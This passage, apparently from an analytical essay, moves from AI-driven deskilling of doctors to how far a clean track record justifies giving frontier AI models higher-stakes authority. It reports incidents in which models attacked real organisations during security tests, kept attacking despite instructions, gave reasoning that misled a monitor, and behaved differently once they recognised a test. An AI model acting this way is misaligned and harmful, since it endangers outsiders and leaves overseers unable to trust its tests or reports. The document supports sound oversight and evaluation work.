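If the AI system is good enough, though, the clinic should let this loop continue. At a 90% share, an AI system with a 4% error rate reduces the clinic's errors from 22.5 to 19.4 a year, even after the doctor has lost skill. The break-even error rate at that share is about 4.9%. An AI system with a 5.2% error rate would beat the practised doctor in a direct comparison but still leave patients slightly worse off, which an organisation will miss if it looks only at the two current records.

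### Reserving cases for doctors

The clinic could reserve some cases for the doctor whatever the records show. In the model, 174 cases a year are enough to keep the doctor level with the 8% system. If the clinic chose these cases at random, it could also use them to compare the doctor and the system fairly.

How a hospital divides the cases it reserves for doctors matters as much as how many it reserves. Suppose a hospital has ten such doctors and 4,000 cases, and the AI system takes 3,600. If the doctors share the remaining 400 equally, each has 40, and together they make about 50 errors. If two doctors take 200 each, they make 30 errors. The other eight no longer get practice, but the hospital keeps two people who can still do the work well. The evidence on surgical volume supports concentrating cases, although minimum caseloads exclude many surgeons and can leave patients with fewer places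 to have surgery.

Reserving cases for doctors leads to more errors when the AI system is better. If the system gets 4% wrong, it would make 16 errors in those 400 cases, compared with the two doctors' 30. It would be hard to justify the 14 extra errors to the patients affected on the grounds that they helped a doctor stay in practice. Where a decision can wait a few minutes, the hospital could ask the doctor to commit to an answer before seeing the AI system's. The doctor still practises, and the patient benefits from both opinions. This suits diagnosis better than surgery.

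### Regular practice without AI

Several doctors have recommended regular work without AI. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest scheduling periods of routine work or simulation without AI. They also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. In their view, doctors who leave one task to a reliable tool may put more effort into others, such as making sure they see the whole lining of the bowel, and this becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills doctors need when the AI fails.

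Trainees may need such practice most. Simar Bajaj, a medical student, and the surgeon Joseph Sakran argue that doctors who forget how to reason may recover the skill, but those who never learned it may not. As 凤凰网 reported in *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), they want trainees to handle some cases entirely without AI, much as the US aviation regulator advises pilots to fly by hand regularly.

The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that regular practice without AI would preserve doctors' skill. Its doctors did 47% of their later examinations without AI, far more than any practice scheme is likely to require, and their detection without it still fell. If AI caused the fall, regularly switching it off did not prevent it. Practice might work better if doctors also saw their own results without AI and could notice a decline. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Lenharo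 that there is no established solution yet.

### Learning from AI

People often perform better while using AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans' hospitals, in which AI raised detection among doctors of every skill level. This is little evidence of how well the same doctors would do without AI. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors also improved with AI, but most of the evidence for a lasting gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors.

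People sometimes learn less when they work with AI. Lenharo describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors, the skill that a reviewer of AI work needs.

Other results are more encouraging. *Reply to Henry and East* cites a retrospective study in which using AI in early endoscopy training improved trainees' later colonoscopies. The amateurs who learned from an AI tutor how to beat strong Go programs also gained a skill they could use themselves.

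Some of the difference may come from whether trainees see the AI's answer before or after giving their own. Bajaj and Sakran describe trainees who used to struggle to list possible diagnoses and then learned from what they had left out. A trainee who asks the AI first gets a nearly perfect list without that effort. Feedback after the trainee has answered should preserve more of the learning, but none of these studies compared the two orders directly.

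### Skills that doctors may no longer need

Some lost skills may not be worth saving. The surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Now, 15 to 20 years later, he says they mostly don't need to open it, because the newer methods can also deal with many of those complications (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*).

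The usual reply is that the AI may suddenly be unavailable, for instance after a cyber-attack. In the model, if the AI were down for ten days a year, the clinic would have to decide about 11 cases without it. An unpractised doctor would get 1.6 of them wrong on average, and a practised one 0.6. This difference is smaller than one might expect, but it could still be too large for emergencies.

A stronger reason to preserve the skill is that doctors need it to check the AI system. Suppose the system with the 8% error rate is marked right or wrong according to a doctor's opinion, and the doctor and the system make errors independently. When they disagree, a practised doctor is wrong about 41% of the time. For a doctor with no practice, the figure is 67%, so most of the errors recorded against the system would be the doctor's.

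## Frontier AI models: what a good record shows about higher stakes

Frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, build their records mostly on work where a mistake does little harm. Organisations then have to decide whether to trust them with work where a mistake could do serious harm. Suppose the insurer's AI system has settled 10,000 small claims without a failure, and the insurer is considering letting it move money between the company's own accounts without approval. By the rule of three, the system's failure rate on small claims is probably below 0.03%. Whether the insurer can infer anything from this about how the system would handle the accounts depends on why it has behaved well.

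### Two explanations for one record

The system may be reliable whatever the stakes, or it may behave well only while little is at stake. Call a system of the second kind conditional, and suppose the insurer thinks there is a 5% chance that it has one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives

P(conditional | record) = 0.05 × P(record | conditional) / (0.05 × P(record | conditional) + 0.95 × P(record | reliable)).

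A conditional system handles small claims as well as a reliable one. If neither ever fails on them, both probabilities on the right are 1, and the result is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95) = 5%. This is the same probability the insurer started with, and it would still be 5% after ten million clean tasks instead of 10,000.

By contrast, a long record without failures is strong evidence against ordinary carelessness. A careless system that fails on one task in 1,000, whatever the stakes, has about a one in 22,000 chance (0.999^10,000) of completing 10,000 tasks without a failure. If the insurer initially put the probability of carelessness at 5%, such a record would reduce it to about one in 420,000.

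An insurer might start out thinking there is a 5% chance that the system is careless and a 5% chance that it is conditional. The record nearly rules out carelessness, which makes both remaining explanations more likely, so the chance of a conditional system rises from 5% to 5.3%.

The argument requires the two kinds of system to behave identically at low stakes. If a conditional system slipped on one small task in 10,000, it would have only a 37% chance of a clean record, so a clean record would lower the suspicion to 1.9%. Nobody knows whether a new AI model with a bad character would show it in small things. People who trust long records often assume that bad character does show this way, and that may be true of many humans.

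A system can be conditional without intending to be. Carol, the board member who earned weight on easy votes and used it on a contested one, acted deliberately, but a change in circumstances can have the same effect. The AI system may have learned from small claims that a request with matching paperwork is genuine, which is nearly always true at that scale because few people forge documents for €80. Requests to move millions attract better forgers, so the rule could fail badly on them.

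Self-driving cars, a common example in debates over giving AI decision power, mostly avoid this problem. Their driverless miles on public roads already put lives at risk, so they build their record under the same stakes they will face later.

### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The tests required a model to attack a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside computers installed, and then entered a security company's database.

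Such failures were very rare in the record as a whole. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated the main features of the worst case in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the transcripts cover several models and many kinds of test. Still, a model that fails most of the time in rare circumstances can have an almost clean record.

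Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct this severe. They had never included a security test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

Anthropic's first explanation was also too generous. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying on. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1% of its steps.

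Even a good outcome could mislead. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran parts of the case, the model kept attacking in most reruns, so its good conduct may have been luck.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that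 this did no real-world harm. The institute's security team discovered the problem through unusual data transfers, so a record of test scores might never have included it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that case in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of 25 reruns, although when asked separately it usually acknowledged that this would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25. An insurer that interviewed its AI system about large transfers might therefore get excellent answers but learn little about how the system would act during a difficult task.

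All of these results come from cybersecurity tests, in which someone has asked the model to attack something. Anthropic, which is assessing its own models, thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use. It found no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. The reruns also start when the harmful plan is already under way, which may make the model more likely to continue. The evidence therefore fits a change in circumstances much better than a hidden plan, but an organisation that promotes a model because of its record needs to worry about both.

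### Good conduct from lack of ability

A model may also have a clean record because it could not have done much harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, a model's failure to act as people intend, as "low". The rating was "very low" in the previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The *Risk Report* assesses "context-dependent" misalignment, which is close to the idea of a conditional system, separately from pervasive misalignment. It lists as a limitation that context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

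Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that assessment for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They thought Anthropic's evidence was much too weak to confidently rule out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

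If a model is safe because it lacks some ability, its good record is weak evidence that a more capable successor will be safe. For example, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security tests and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Two models never did, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in 300 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 500. But in its written reasoning for not attacking, Opus 5.5 mostly described an attack as harmful or outside the task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles.

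If GPT-5.5's runs were independent, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.6%. In the same tests, OpenAI's later models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 7% and 32% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that growing capability may explain part of this increase. An organisation that used GPT-5.5's record to judge its successors would have greatly underestimated their failure rates.

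### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's models changed in the opposite direction. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while the later Opus 5 did so in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the drop comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.

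A model may also be able to recognise tests more often than its written reasoning shows. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it said 45% of the time that the purpose was to test alignment.

In Anthropic's own simulation, the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, far more often than in AISI's tests. They did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A model that recognises a simulation may therefore behave worse than it would in real use because it concludes that nobody can get hurt, or better because it suspects that its conduct is being tested.

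GPT-6 Astra's results are especially hard to interpret for this reason. In 89% of its runs, it wrote that the tool responses were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may be higher than it would be in a real system, although the attacks still broke the rules of the task.

Bad conduct should count even when a model thinks it is in a simulation, because the models in the real incidents often thought so too. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that a model showed signs of believing it was in a simulation in 0.76% of real internal work. They recommend treating harmful conduct in tests as important evidence regardless of what the model believes.

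Training can also make a good record hard to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the tests. If it did, a good score would not be evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

### What records are still good for

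Taken to its extreme, the two-hypothesis argument would prevent anyone from earning authority. A patient embezzler would also have handled small claims honestly for nine years, just as the claims handler did. If the insurer refused all evidence from conduct, it could never promote the handler or the AI system, however well they behaved.

With handlers, though, the insurer can learn from others who moved from small claims to large ones. If 1,000 handlers made that move and ten stole, the insurer could reasonably estimate a 1% chance that the next one will steal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* similarly uses experience with earlier models as evidence about new ones. This is sensible, but there have been few earlier models, and each new one may differ from them in the abilities that matter.

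Records are also very good at exposing common failures. A system that mishandles one small claim in 100 will almost certainly reveal this within 1,000 claims, and an organisation can then fix the system or withhold authority. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that in the incidents of 2026, the agents' bad behaviour became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. If dangerous conduct usually appears first in a mild form, records will give some warning. However, the known incidents are the ones that agents failed to hide, so they can't show how often agents hide bad behaviour successfully.

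Raising the stakes in small steps would make records more informative. With ten levels of stakes, and the 5% suspicion divided equally among the levels at which the system might start to misbehave, clean work at the first five levels would reduce the suspicion to 2.6%, and clean work at the first nine to 0.5%. But if the system would misbehave only at the top level, good conduct at the other nine would reveal nothing.

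A remaining suspicion doesn't always rule out a promotion. If the insurer gains €1 million when the system is reliable and loses €10 million when it is not, a 5% suspicion leaves an expected gain of

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = €0.45 million.

If the possible loss is €100 million, the insurer should expect to lose about €4 million. A cap on transfers could make the promotion worthwhile again by limiting the loss, much as Utah's short list of drugs limits the damage an AI prescriber can do.

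### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

To reduce its 5% suspicion, the insurer needs evidence that would look different if the system were conditional. High-stakes tests could provide this if the system can't tell them from real use. Suppose a conditional system passes every test it recognises and fails the rest. If it recognises each test with probability d, its chance of passing all n independent tests is d^n. The table gives the insurer's suspicion after 20 tests without a failure.

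| Chance of recognising each test | Remaining suspicion |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.000005% |
| 90% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 5% |

So the tests don't need to be perfect. Even if a conditional system recognised nine in ten, 20 of them would be far stronger evidence than 10,000 small claims. But a system that recognises one test may be more likely to recognise the others. If there is a 90% chance that it recognises all 20 and a 10% chance that it recognises none, a clean result reduces the suspicion only to 4.5%. Tests built in the same way may share a feature that lets the system recognise them all, so the insurer should vary how it builds them.

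Realistic tests are also becoming harder to make. Järviniemi and colleagues started their replays from the real incident, but they left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis because it was too aware of the simulation.

Evidence from inside the model could help if a conditional system differs internally from a reliable one. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and found weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. But such tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic still trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than it trusts these tools.

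Those sources have problems too. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. Its written reasoning would also have misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors into accepting that the environment was simulated. In Anthropic's tests, its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of conduct.

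To use an internal warning sign, the insurer would need to know how often the sign appears in conditional and reliable systems. If it appeared in 80% of conditional systems and 10% of reliable ones, its absence would lower the probability that a system is conditional from 5% to 1.2%. Researchers could estimate such rates by deliberately training some models to misbehave only at high stakes, but models that become conditional by accident may differ internally from these.

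Outside evaluators can check whether a developer has overlooked or left out failures if they see more than the developer's summary. For their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the missing material mattered to the findings. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

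Evaluators can also compare developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. If several companies give evaluators similar access, each can learn what to look for from failures at the others.

Preparing for outside review can uncover failures. Anthropic's first search of its security tests missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, and its staff noticed them only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, but it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Claude may share blind spots with the models it is checking. METR's agreement to investigate the incidents also covers transcripts from outside the period when they occurred,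 so its staff can look for failures that Claude missed.
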